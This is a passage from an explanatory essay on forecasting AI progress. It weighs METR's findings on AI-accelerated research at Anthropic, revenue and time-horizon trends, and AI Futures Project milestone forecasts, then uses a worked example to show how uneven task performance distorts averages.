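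A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. The fastest-growing companies come to dominate total revenue, but gains in an overall success rate come to depend on the slowest-improving tasks, because success on the others cannot rise above 100%.

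METR had other evidence for AI's role, but the public part is weak. In informal polls, staff who used the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. With research compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula would convert that to 3.9 times the pace, twice what the index shows. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

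Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the studies of software output make it hard to defend the assumption that a line's value hasn't changed. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.5.

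The strongest evidence may be in the parts that Anthropic redacted, which include most of what METR found informative. METR writes that this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. But the redactions don't all make Anthropic look better. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had also compared the public and private versions of an August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

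Even if the figure of 1.9 is correct, we can infer little from it about an uneven profile. METR warns that AECI mostly measures performance on tasks that are easy to verify. If the pace doubled for everything the researcher does, her average would reach 95% after 1.4 years instead of 2.8, and infrastructure code would reach it after 2.0 years instead of 4.0. If the pace doubled only for monitoring and analysis, the average would reach 95% after 2.3 years, and infrastructure code would still take 4.0.

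The economist Robin Hanson doubts that gains in mathematics and coding carry over to most other work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, he notes that AI isn't gaining much traction in most other jobs. He lists other possible explanations for METR's figure, including a one-time jump and companies training towards the measures. He also cites a revenue plateau, but this is weaker evidence because customers can be slow to adopt a tool that works.

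### Forecasts from expert judgement

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combines such trends with its members' judgement. It forecasts milestones instead of scores. Two of the milestones are a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work.

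In the group's November 2026 update, quoted in a later issue of thezvi, all its forecasters expect the first of these in 2027 and give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, moved his median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

The group names METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest influence on its update, so its forecast isn't independent support for METR's conclusion. If extra compute explains most of the acceleration, both the forecast and the conclusion lose much of their basis. The forecast also treats "research taste", the ability to choose good ideas, as the main remaining limit on AI researchers, but no index of well-specified tasks measures it directly. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest that AI mainly assists people there and doesn't yet make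 large contributions on its own.

The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. In its *AI 2027* scenario, presented in April 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents set off rapid progress in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that by December 2025 a new model gave May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, partly because it included shortages of power, data centres and chips. Less than a year later, the forecasters were predicting 2027 again.

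Uneven performance was one reason for the earlier delay. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said in early 2026 that many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. METR's November report showed faster growth in an index that reduces performance across tasks to one number, so it gave no reason to think that AI had become less uneven.

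Another way to use judgement is to ask a large panel the same precisely worded question, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with specialists and with people who have a record of accurate forecasts. The panel's median depends less on any one group's model, but it doesn't show which trends the members extended or whether they made the same mistake.

### Forecasts that can already be checked

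The seven-month doubling time was too slow. OpenAI's o1 had a 40-minute horizon in December 2024, which would have grown to 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026 at that rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours that month, and the lower limit of its interval was 5 hours. This check uses only two models, but an error of more than fourfold in 14 months is too large to be explained by noise.

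Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were also too low, if METR is right. Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Kokotajlo had given benchmark trends only about a 4% chance of speeding up as they did.

*AI 2027* did worse on task length. Naam writes that its fast scenario had agents completing software tasks several months long by now, but he cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours, about a working week, for the best available models. Yet Lifland calculates that AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be true because the scenario assumed that task length and research speed would increase together, whereas Anthropic seems to have sped up its research with agents that can't yet do months of work on their own.

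Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 has held up better in the view of Scott Alexander, who was already volunteering for Kokotajlo's project when he reviewed it on Astral Codex Ten. Where the essay got dates wrong, it predicted events too late. It put US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't appear. A sympathetic reader's verdict on a wide-ranging story is a weaker test than a dated numerical forecast, and most of those forecasts are for 2027 or later.

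Mertens and colleagues could test their forecast sooner. Their trend implies about 80% success on 90-minute tasks by late 2026, so repeating the survey with current models would show whether the trend is holding.

### A stalled task and a sudden gain

Any method based on an average would fail if one kind of task stopped improving. If infrastructure code stayed at 25% while the rest gained one logit a year, the researcher's average would rise from 63% to 75% in the first year. Extending that rise on the logit scale gives 95% after 4.3 years, but the average can never exceed 85%. If nobody tests the stalled work, the horizon trend would not show the stall either, and neither would the index.

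Uneven performance across tasks affects forecasts of full automation the most, because full automation requires agents to succeed at every kind of task. In a post quoted by thezvi, Todd extrapolates Anthropic's measure of how much of its research Claude "leads" and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The trend so far comes from the work Claude took over first, which was presumably the easiest to hand over.

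A single fix could make the same methods too pessimistic. Suppose the agent mostly fails at infrastructure code because it can't see the cluster's logs, and after a year someone gives it access. Success on that work jumps from 48% to 90%, and the average rises from 79% to 88%. Infrastructure code then reaches 95% after 1.75 years instead of 4.0, and the average reaches it after 2.0 years instead of 2.8. Jumps of this size have occurred on single tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 reliably completed machine-learning problems that its predecessor had mostly failed.

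The researcher couldn't predict either surprise from her past success rates, but she might be able to from the failed attempts. If she sorted them by cause and found that one missing tool or permission explained most of them, she could expect a sudden gain once someone supplied it. If every failure had a different cause, slow progress would be the safer guess.
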